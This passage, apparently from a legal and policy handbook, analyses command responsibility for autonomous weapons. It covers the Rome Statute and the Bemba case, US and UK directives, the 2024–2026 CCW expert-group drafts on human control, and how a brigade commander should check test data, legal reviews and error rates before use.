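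The wording of the Rome Statute appears stricter. Under Article 28, as published by Public.Law, a military commander is liable if he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". In 2009 the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba said that this imposes an active duty to find out what the troops are doing, whether or not any information about crimes is available. The trial judges found that Bemba had actually known, so they did not need to apply the "should have known" test, and the appeal judges decided the case on other grounds. The ICRC regards the different wordings as essentially one idea, constructive knowledge, which treats a person as knowing what she ought to have known. According to an article published by the Global Policy Forum, the wordings do differ in substance, and "should have known" is preferable because it does more to hold commanders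 accountable.

The ICC holds civilian superiors to a less demanding standard than military commanders. A manager at the manufacturer could be liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the ICC, so their commanders would normally face national courts, although the ICC can also try them for crimes committed in a member state.

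### Which measures are enough

Article 28, as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, requires "all necessary and reasonable measures" within the commander's power to prevent or repress the crimes or submit them to the authorities. Measures are necessary if they suit the task and reasonable if the commander is able to take them. Before a crime, they may include training her forces, giving specific orders, demanding reports, postponing an operation or removing a dangerous subordinate. Afterwards, she must punish the offender or refer the case to somebody who can. Punishing the offender does not excuse her failure to prevent a crime she could have prevented.

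Bemba's case shows how much room there is for disagreement about whether a commander has done enough. He sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president, but mostly stayed in Congo. According to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018), the trial judges convicted him in 2016 over murder, rape and pillaging by those troops, and sentenced him to 18 years. He had responded to reports of crimes by setting up inquiries, warning his soldiers in a speech and having seven of them tried for looting, but the trial judges considered these steps far too limited.

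In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The ICC explained that some of the convictions concerned acts outside the charges. On the rest, the majority found that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took, including making too little allowance for how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) also quotes the judgment as saying that measures "cannot be faulted merely because of shortfalls in their execution". A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to let it work independently, even if it works badly. As Buchan and Tsagourias read the judgment, she is at fault if the shortcomings were serious, she knew about them, and she had the authority and practical means to correct them.

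Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* criticises the majority for attributing to the trial judges errors that their judgment does not clearly contain, and for leaving questions about remote commanders unanswered. Those questions matter for autonomous weapons because a commander may be far from both the operators and the strikes. But the brigade commander could not rely on much of Bemba's defence, because he needed witnesses in another country, while she can call for the video and the approval record from her desk.

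### Three strikes on the valley road

Suppose that the brigade destroys a truck of vegetables on three different days, each time killing the driver.

On the first day, an operator sees the vegetables but approves the strike anyway because he wants to punish the villagers. He has committed a war crime while under the commander's control. If nothing had suggested that he might do this, the knowledge element is not met and she is not liable for the strike, though she must act once she learns of it. But suppose his company commander had reported to her a week earlier that the operator talked about killing villagers, and had asked her to remove him. She then had much the same kind of notice as the appeal judges described in Čelebići, and could avoid liability only by showing that she had taken reasonable steps, such as taking him off the munitions.

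On the second day, an operator approves a mistaken recommendation without looking at the image. He believed the software and did not intend to kill a civilian, so the ICC would probably find that he committed no crime. Without a crime, his commander would not be liable, however lax her supervision was. A court that accepts recklessness could find that he did commit one if he knew the software was often wrong and didn't care.

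The number of approvals complicates this. On the market morning described earlier, about half of some twenty alerts were wrong. If an operator who knows this approves one alert, it is about as likely to be wrong as right. If he approves all twenty, and each independently has an even chance of being wrong, the probability that every vehicle was military is about one in a million. A prosecutor could argue that he was virtually certain to kill civilians at some point that morning. The defence would answer that he never directed an attack at civilians, because he aimed only at vehicles the software had labelled as carriers. No international court appears to have decided the point.

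On the third day, the operator checks the image properly, the limits are sensible and the tests were thorough, but the software misreads the truck in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the operator misreads it too. No human has committed a crime, so that element is not met. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a first malfunction will often end this way but puts both the superior and the operator on notice. If the operator later uses the faulty weapon with the intent the crime requires, and his superior has not prevented it, she can be liable. Spadaro adds that she may have to take the system out of use until engineers have corrected it.

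That solution fails if the commander learns of the fault and tells nobody. The operator still lacks criminal intent when the munition hits the next truck, so command responsibility again does not apply. The prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly, for letting the launches continue although she knew what would happen. The Rome Statute allows this, because a person can commit a crime through someone else who is not criminally responsible.

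### Treating the machine as the subordinate

The third case is the loophole that Crootof described, and the second case leaves a similar one. Lawyers call such loopholes an accountability gap. One proposal is to treat the machine as the subordinate.

Buchan and Tsagourias make this argument for autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks. They observe that a soldier, like such a program, makes his own decisions within a system of command that directs, supervises and corrects him. A commander can give a program orders, restrict its targets, monitor it, modify it and withdraw it. If she can do these things in practice, they say, she has effective control over it. If she cannot reach it, for example because it is inside a closed network, her control is doubtful and a court must look at the facts. They exclude a program that pursues its own goals outside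 her command.

They then have to find a crime. They suggest that a program could meet the definitions of knowledge and intent, since it can detect circumstances and predict the results of its actions. But they prefer to drop the mental requirement, so that the wrongful act alone would be enough. They note that a court may excuse a soldier who kills civilians while severely mentally ill, yet his commander can still be liable for failing to stop him. This fits their view that a commander's offence is her own neglect of duty rather than a share in her subordinate's crime. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view in the case of Sefer Halilović, but the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible "for crimes" that others commit.

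Spadaro rejects each part of the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Most of the signs of control that the ICC's judges listed, such as promotion, discipline and ideology, concern people. Commanders can also direct, restrict and withdraw a howitzer, but that does not make it a subordinate. A commander cannot punish a program or send it to court, so she could never perform two of the duties on which command responsibility rests. The mentally ill soldier differs from a machine because his excuse is an exception for someone who could normally have been guilty, and a machine can never be guilty.

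Spadaro's answer is the stronger reading of current law. If a wrongful result is enough, the second element adds almost nothing, and a commander could be criminally liable for an event in which no human subordinate did anything wrong. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require proof that she should have known and failed to act, so they are not proposing liability without fault. Their proposal is closer to a new offence of negligently supervising a dangerous weapon. A legislature could create that offence openly, without deciding whether a munition can have intent.

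Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, would instead change the standard for judging the commander. They argue that she can't meet the "should have known" test for systems that carry out many tasks at once. They want courts to ask whether she acted reasonably, and they want states to train commanders widely enough that her peers can judge this. If a violation was foreseeable and the officials who reviewed and bought the weapon approved its use anyway, they would hold those officials liable instead of her.

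The first half of this proposal may change less than it seems, because the "should have known" standard already depends on what a reasonable commander would have known in her position. The second half would cover people whom the doctrine now misses, but officials may have approved the brigade's software years before the war. Ford cites research by Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no war crimes trial that supports convicting someone for acts done before the armed conflict began.

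### Whether direct liability closes the gap

Some lawyers think the gap is smaller than it looks, because a person always decides to use the weapon. Spadaro cites the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks the problem is overstated. Ford argues that existing law can regulate most such weapons and that commanders and planners can be directly liable for deploying them. If a commander and a planner both know that a weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters in a certain place and send it there together, a court could arguably convict them as joint perpetrators.

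Ford accepts that the link between decision and death weakens the longer a weapon acts without a human. An operator who activates an air-defence missile that destroys an airliner ten seconds later has clearly caused the deaths. If a weapon activated in January shoots down an airliner in April, a court would have to ask how well the software could distinguish civilian aircraft, whether anyone had tested it in that environment, and whether the commander understood its limits. In Ford's view, the commander can be criminally liable without having intended the deaths if her conduct was grossly negligent, meaning blatantly at odds with the standards that applied to her.

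If gross negligence is enough for guilt, a commander who launches autonomous munitions over a market without reading the test results could be a war criminal, and little gap in criminal responsibility would remain. If the court requires virtual certainty, as the ICC generally does, she probably has not committed a war crime. The ICC would also acquit an artillery officer who carelessly shelled the same market, so the gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. These weapons make it more serious because a larger share of wrongful deaths may come from carelessness rather than a wish to kill.

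In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. They argue that a commander's general knowledge of what the system could do would not be enough to establish liability under the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling in Blaškić, though the Rome Statute leaves more room to do so. This is a good argument about a first strike, but it is weaker for later ones because the earlier strikes will have left records.

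### Error reports, alerts and unread logs

Yamashita could say that no messages reached him. A commander with modern munitions will find it harder to claim ignorance, because the systems may record each recommendation, approval and strike. But what a commander is put on notice of depends on what the particular record shows.

An error report, such as a message that the software misreads trucks in low sun, gives a commander notice of a fault in the machine. Ford would treat a commander who learns that a system cannot reliably distinguish civilians as having constructive knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias say the same of a commander who learns of mistakes in an exercise, technical reports of a defect, or even press reports. This goes too far for command responsibility in its present form, because a faulty sensor is not a subordinate committing a crime. The error report becomes notice of a possible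 crime if the commander also learns that her operators know of the fault and are still approving every truck as a target. Until then, it is relevant to the precautions she must take herself and to her direct liability if she keeps launching attacks.

A log of approvals is more useful here because it records what people did. The sixty approvals of four seconds each, described earlier, do not prove a crime, but they are alarming enough to meet the Strugar test. A low error rate in the test results would not meet it, because every targeting system makes some mistakes, and if a small known risk amounted to notice, every commander would always be on notice. But if the number of misread trucks doubled in a week, that could be alarming enough.

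What an alert proves about a commander's knowledge depends on when she receives it. Buchan and Tsagourias suppose that a weapon reports each target to the commander before it attacks. If it reports a civilian target and she does nothing, a court can infer that she knew beforehand. The court can't infer this if the weapon attacks a fraction of a second after the report, but from then on she knows what has happened and must act on it. They would also not infer knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. The last exception should be narrow. Ten thousand lines of data may be unmanageable for a brigade commander, but a staff officer can sort them by approval time in a few minutes, and a reasonable commander would have asked for that before the operation.

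A record that shows no problems can also be wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed the plant's operators false readings that looked normal. If villagers report that farmers have been killed, those reports give the commander notice even if the brigade's log shows only military targets.

A commander who leaves the records unread still risks being treated as having had notice of what they contain. In Čelebići, the appeal judges said that information need only have been provided or available to the superior, who need not have actually acquainted himself with it. The law is less certain if nobody sent her the information or nobody recorded it. The table assumes that the record would have revealed alarming conduct by an operator.

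| Test | Report in her inbox, unread | Log on the brigade's server, never requested | No log kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86(2): "had information" | Very likely notice | Arguable | No notice from this source |
| Yugoslavia tribunal: "had reason to know" | Notice | Probably notice if she could easily open it | No notice from this source |
| Rome Statute: "should have known" | Notice | Notice if a reasonable commander would have asked for it | Possibly liable for not having arranged to find out |

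Under the first two tests, a commander who sets up a good reporting system and neglects it may be worse off than one who never set one up. On the 2009 reading, the Rome Statute removes the advantage of having no system. This is the best argument for its test where machines are concerned, since logging usually takes little effort. Even under the older tests, ignorance is a defence only if it is genuine. If the commander tells her staff to stop sending her the approval times, a prosecutor will ask why, and judges may infer that she already suspected what they would show.

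## Military directives and the Geneva draft rules

Most of a commander's mistakes will never reach an international court. If a brigade commander lets untrained operators fly autonomous munitions and nobody dies, she has committed no war crime, but her superiors can still discipline her for disobeying a defence ministry directive. Such a directive may require more than the law of war does, and it is usually more detailed about training and procedures. Diplomats in Geneva have also drafted international rules for autonomous weapons, but so far these are not binding.

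### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The American directive of 2023, DoDD 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level. American officials defend this vagueness by arguing that the right level differs by weapon and place. A ship's crew under missile attack, for example, has less time to think than soldiers watching a village street. Exercising judgement over the use of force is also different from steering the weapon, so a commander could arguably satisfy the directive by carefully choosing which road the weapon covers and during which hours, even if nobody watches the video feed afterwards.

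The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. For example, a munition that the brigade sends to search the upper road until six must not drift down to the market at ten past. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The operator's screen must be easy for a trained person to understand, show the state of the system, and come with clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

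The directive makes the armed services responsible for training and requires them to certify that operators have had it. They must also write doctrine and procedures for each system, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do on its own. The senior officers who run American operations in each region must use a weapon in keeping with its design, its tests, its operators' training and the approval it received. Brigades receive these duties through orders. If testers tried the munitions only against armoured vehicles in open desert, a brigade commander who used them against trucks in a populated valley would probably exceed what the department had approved.

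Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent case, but not the legal review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode. The brigade's munitions have one, so they need approval even if the commander plans to have an operator authorize every strike. She should ask for the conditions attached to that approval, because they may allow less than the hardware can do.

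A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an updated version of the directive. The 2023 text applies until the department replaces it, so an American officer should check which edition is in force before relying on its wording. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes, with a first working capability due by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

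### Software outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems but not decision-support systems. Suppose the brigade acquires a separate program that studies drone video and proposes trucks for the target list, and an ordinary artillery battery then fires at them. The directive would not require anyone to certify the program's users, although the program's mistakes could kill as many farmers as the munitions' mistakes. Other American policies do cover such software, including the department's 2020 ethical principles for artificial intelligence, but those principles are far more general than the directive.

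Targeting doctrine matters more here because it describes how a headquarters finds, checks and approves targets, whatever tools it uses. Bloomberg reported that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it when she judges that exceptional circumstances require it. She would therefore need a better reason to skip a doctrinal check on the software's output than that the software is usually right.

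British policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out principles for artificial intelligence throughout defence, so they apply to programs that only recommend targets as well as to weapons that select their own. People who work with a system must have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs, somebody must be responsible for the results, and the ministry must define how humans exercise control. A later directive, JSP 936 (2024), turns the principles into requirements for British defence organisations. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. Neither government specifies how long an operator must spend on an image.

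### The experts' group in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to write a "set of elements" for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

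The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, details what the experts had in mind for commanders and their forces. The group changed the draft in the following months, so a commander can learn from it but should not cite it as an agreed rule. Like most of Additional Protocol I, it is addressed to states and would reach commanders through national orders.

The draft covers only autonomous weapons. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded just before the group adopted its report that a system meets the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. By that reading, the brigade's munitions are autonomous weapons even on days when operators approve every strike. He also said that a group of targets counts as "specific" only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves.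 The American directive draws much the same distinction.

### What the draft would ask of commanders

Under the draft rules, states should ensure that autonomous weapons operate "under a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. Another passage refers to a "responsible chain of human command and control", so a program that passes targets from one weapon to the next cannot take the place of an officer. The brigade could sensibly meet this with an order naming who may activate the munitions, who may change their limits and who judges whether the expected effects are lawful. Israel wanted to keep the reference to the chain of command but cut the rest of the passage, which it found confusing because it mixed command with legal and ethical assessment.

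The draft then lists ways to keep a weapon's effects under control. States should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human, for example by learning during use;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

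These are close to the operating limits a commander would set anyway, and she still chooses the actual hours and areas. The restriction to military objects would have changed the most, because it would have let the brigade's munitions hunt tanks by themselves but not requisitioned trucks. The experts removed this restriction before July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for its return and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers, who would be killed if a weapon struck the bus an hour too late.

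During the last week of talks, the chair's proposed wording also omitted the number of engagements. Norway accepted that the general phrase "scale of operation" covered it but wanted the specific words back. It thought a weapon that must stop after a set number of strikes until someone reauthorises it is more likely to keep to what the commander intended. Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC also wanted to keep the reference to the number of engagements.

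The draft's training provisions go beyond Article 83 of the Protocol, which covers only instruction in the law. The draft would have states test their systems in realistic simulations and give guidance and training to operators and to those in the chain of command. Both groups should understand the system's capabilities and limitations in the circumstances where they expect to use it. The chair later softened a related passage, which now asked states to ensure that a system's use and effects can be understood. He explained in September, in a United Nations transcript, that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The difference matters because a commander who receives a thick manual a day before launch has the means to understand the weapon but may not understand it.

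The Geneva draft rules address automation bias in one sentence, under which states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, regards this bias as a threat to meaningful human control. The draft specifies no method for reducing the bias and no way to measure success. A state could therefore claim to have complied by adding an hour to a training course, and the draft provides no standard for showing that this was too little. Experiments can test whether such courses help.

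The passage on incidents uses stronger language. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The word "may" means that a commander under such a rule would report a strike on a vegetable truck before anyone had determined whether it violated IHL. In September the chair shortened a paragraph on accountability, apparently this one, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

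The July draft had also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This could have helped investigators, because even a well-run inquiry can fail if a system keeps no usable record of why it chose a truck. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms, along with the references to design, development and ethics, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to stress the losses, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had forced late changes.

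### The dispute over "human control"

Under the December draft, lawful use needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week the chair changed the order to "control and human judgment", and he kept that order when he presented the final report. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition, records the debate and shows why delegations cared about the word order.

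Israel argued that "human judgement and control", read as one idea, suggests that a human must keep controlling the weapon throughout its operation. Humans can also exercise judgement beforehand, through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and no person could usefully intervene. The United Kingdom preferred the new order because direct human action is only one of many measures that armed forces use to control weapons.

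Pakistan replied that all of those measures are human, because only people can set the area, the duration and the target profile. It added that if the text attaches "human" only to judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway feared that the human role in using force would shrink as machines take over more tasks. It wanted the text to say that people must apply the law to the facts and must also be able to apply their conclusion to the weapon. But Norway and Pakistan both accepted that this need not mean constant direct control. The ICRC similarly held that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily over the weapon itself.

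Once constant control was no longer under consideration, the harder disagreement was over when people must judge whether a use will be lawful. The chair's wording said that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use will comply with the law. Norway read this to mean that a decision before activation would always be enough, and objected that the duty of constant care requires people to reconsider when circumstances change. Israel objected to the same words because they might require a human determination for each use.

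Suppose a brigade commander checks the traffic figures at dawn, finds the road empty and launches an autonomous weapon. At eight, a funeral procession turns onto the road while the enemy is jamming the radio link. She decided carefully, but she can do nothing about the procession. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. It said that if care is enough, a diligent commander has met her obligation regardless of what the system was capable of doing.

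Norway and Ireland proposed wording that would require people to keep the ability to act on their judgements. Norway assured Singapore that this meant only the ability to act when the law calls for a judgement, so an air-defence crew would not have to approve each shot. The existing duty to cancel unlawful attacks supports part of Norway's case, but it doesn't clearly forbid launching a weapon that nobody can recall. Norway's wording would make such a launch much harder to justify near a market, which may be why Israel and others had serious concerns about Ireland's similar text.

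States also disagreed about whether the listed measures are duties. Israel, South Korea and the United States regarded them as tools that a commander may use where appropriate, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, noting that they set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC has the better argument, at least for limits on time and area, which a commander needs to assess proportionality.

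### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law, including IHL, fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It considers human control important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide its form. It also expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm from fighting. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and it has argued in the talks that human control is not itself a requirement of IHL (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Israel agrees on both points. These states see no reason to add a rule about how people must achieve a lawful result if the law already judges an attack by its expected effects.

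Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" sets no new standard. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want other states to use the report as evidence that the Protocol's rules bind Türkiye through customary law.

Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law has some bearing on autonomous weapons, but Austria worries that states will weaken that law by each interpreting it in their own way. The ICRC wants new rules because it thinks some uses carry too much risk even if existing law might permit them. It would restore the limit to military objects and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic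 combat in which this would not go badly wrong. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire the weapons.

Saying that existing law applies does not answer these arguments, because two conscientious commanders could apply Article 57 to the valley road and reach different conclusions about the trucks. Under a ban on autonomous attacks on anything but military objects, they would reach the same conclusion. But the ban would also stop some otherwise lawful attacks that might have spared civilians, for instance if the alternative were an artillery barrage. A treaty would also bind only the states that join it.

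### The mandate of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

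On 21 November 2026 the conference instead agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and one option is a binding protocol to the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, as Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, states would still have to adopt and ratify it, and brigade commanders would probably first encounter it through a change to their own ministry's directive.

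## Before use: learning the system's limits and setting its task

The people who write directives cannot know how many civilian trucks will be on a particular road on a given day. A commander who wants to use autonomous munitions there has to combine what others know about the weapon with what her own staff know about the road, and then set limits on its use that suit both.

### What to obtain, and from whom

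She needs five kinds of information before she authorises any use.

| What she needs | Who should have it | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and the conditions of the tests | The testers or the procurement office, through higher headquarters | Run a trial over the road without warheads. Until then, have an operator approve every strike, or use another weapon |
| Known failures | The manufacturer, the procurement office and other units that use the system | Ask the other units directly |
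| Software changes since the tests | The manufacturer's technician and the office that releases updates | Return to the tested version, or treat the system as untested |
| The legal review and its conditions | The ministry's lawyers, through her own legal adviser | Do not use the weapon |
| Current information on civilians in the area | Her intelligence officer, officers who deal with local authorities, aid organisations | Send a drone to look, or wait |

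A commander needs more than a single accuracy figure. She should ask for separate error rates for military and civilian vehicles. She should also ask how many of each kind the testers used, what the ground, light and weather were like, and whether anyone tried to deceive the system.

People often know about failures that nobody has reported. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building a Pentagon project that uses artificial intelligence. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but a commander should still not treat an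 absence of failure reports as good news until she knows that someone is collecting them.

To check for software changes, she can start by comparing the version number the testers used with the one on her munitions. An update that fixes the low-sun error may introduce another. American commanders can now ask for more detail where developers have used AI to write or test the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires development teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Meeting these requirements does not show how the changed weapon performs on a particular road.

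The brigade can find out some of that itself. It could fly a munition without its warhead, or a reusable drone with the same sensor, along the road for a few mornings and record which vehicles the software flags. Two analysts would then label the vehicles from the images without seeing which ones the software had flagged. On a busy road, this soon produces a traffic count and a usable estimate of how often the software flags civilian vehicles. The estimate of how often it misses tanks will be much weaker, because few tanks will pass. The analysts may also be unable to tell a requisitioned truck from a farmer's, so the intelligence officer has to help with those.

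Information on civilians goes out of date fastest. A traffic count from a winter Tuesday is a poor guide to traffic on a harvest market day, so every count needs a date and an hour. If families have started fleeing along the road since the last count, the commander needs a new one.

Sometimes the commander has no time to fill the gaps. If an armoured column is about to reach the brigade's positions, she cannot run a three-day trial, but she can still restrict the munitions to tanks on one empty stretch of road for half an hour. She cannot make up for a missing legal review, however urgent the situation, because she has no authority to conduct one. Whenever she goes ahead without an item, she should write down what was missing, whom she asked and why she could not wait, and if she cannot give a convincing reason, she should probably wait.

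### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops or buys a weapon. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, considers the duty arguably part of customary law and notes that the United States began reviewing its weapons before the treaty existed.

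The lawyers assess the weapon for the use its developers intend, so a favourable review doesn't clear it for every use. The commander needs to see the intended use in writing. Corn recommends that the military define it early as a "task and purpose", which armies already use in orders. For the brigade's munitions, the task might be to find and attack armoured vehicles on roads, and the purpose might be to keep reinforcements from reaching the front. A commander who reads this can see that nobody has reviewed the munitions for attacks on requisitioned trucks. If she wants to attack them, her legal adviser has to take the question back to the reviewers.

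The review may also impose conditions, such as a minimum distance from towns or a working radio link. The commander needs to see the conditions themselves, as she does with a ministry's approval of the weapon. An update that changes how the software selects targets may mean that the review no longer covers the weapon.

Some states may have no weapon review to show the commander. Corn found that very few states had set up a robust review programme, and he suggests buyers may have assumed the producing country had already checked the weapon. Each state has to decide for itself, partly because the buyer and the producer may have joined different treaties. If the brigade's country bought its munitions abroad, it needs to do its own review even if the manufacturer supplies a certificate.

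### Why tested accuracy does not carry over

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reviewers agree to a wider target profile that covers requisitioned trucks as well as tanks and carriers. Trucks are harder to identify, so the software is slightly less accurate than was assumed earlier for carriers alone. It flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and, by mistake, 4 per cent of civilian ones. The testers drove 1,000 vehicles past it, half of them military. On the valley road, 1,000 vehicles pass in a day, but only 50 are military.

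| | Test range | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 950 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 4% | 46% |
| Vehicles labelled correctly | 93% | 96% |

Of the 470 vehicles flagged at the test range, 20 were civilian, compared with 38 of the 83 flagged on the road. As in the earlier comparison of a market morning with a night, the error rates are the same and only the traffic differs. Overall accuracy is higher on the road because most vehicles there are civilian and the software correctly ignores most of them. A program that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent of the vehicles on that road correctly.

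The staff can repeat the calculation for any road. If *p* is the military share of the traffic, *h* the share of military vehicles that the software flags and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it flags, the civilian share of flagged vehicles is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]. With the rates above, about 29 per cent of the traffic would have to be military for the civilian share of flagged vehicles to fall to one in ten.

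In the mode where the munitions attack by themselves, they strike the vehicles they flag. If the commander sends four munitions over this traffic and their errors are independent, the chance that all four hit military vehicles is about 9 per cent.

Error rates can also change from place to place. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) imagines a ground robot that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. In ordinary light, with familiar objects, a commander might reasonably believe the report. But the robot may have detected only cardboard wheels that the enemy cut out to fool the sensor, or fog may be causing the software to mistake every vehicle for a truck. The confidence score measures how well the image fits the software's model, and it can stay high when the model no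 longer matches real conditions. If dust in the valley doubled the civilian error rate to 8 per cent, 76 of 121 flagged vehicles would be civilian, or 63 per cent.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the testers had used only 100 civilian vehicles and seen four false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. On the road, the system could then wrongly flag between about 10 and about 95 vehicles a day.

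The technician may be able to raise the score that a vehicle needs before the software flags it. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70 per cent of military vehicles and 1 per cent of civilian ones. On the road, it would then flag 35 military vehicles and nine or ten civilian ones. This would cut the civilian share of flagged vehicles to about 21 per cent, but the software would miss ten more military vehicles. CSET wants commanders to prepare their forces to adjust settings in this way as conditions and risk tolerance change. The brigade would also need test results for the new setting.

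### Choosing the operating limits

A commander has more influence over which vehicles pass in front of the sensors than over how well the software identifies them. The Geneva draft left her to set the values of the operating limits.

The choice of hours may matter most on this road. Suppose the intelligence officer finds that 40 of the 50 military vehicles, but only 30 of the 950 civilian ones, travel between one and four in the morning. If the software works as well in the dark, it will flag 36 military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle in those hours. The civilian share of flagged vehicles falls from 46 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the system misses the ten military vehicles that travel at other times. The enemy may also notice the pattern and start driving by day, and the brigade would then need a new count.

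She also has to decide how long each munition stays active within those hours. A short period prevents it from acting on outdated information about the road. If a drone checked the road at one o'clock, a munition that searches until half past one relies on information no more than 30 minutes old, while one that searches until three could be relying on information two hours old. But short periods also mean more launches, more gaps in coverage and more work for tired operators.

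Limiting the target types excludes objects whose status the software cannot judge, such as requisitioned trucks. The commander could let the munitions attack tanks and carriers on their own but require an operator to approve each strike on a truck. This will let some supplies through, and the enemy may respond by moving more of them in trucks. The limit also does not protect ambulances built on the same hull as carriers, so she must still find out whether any use the road.

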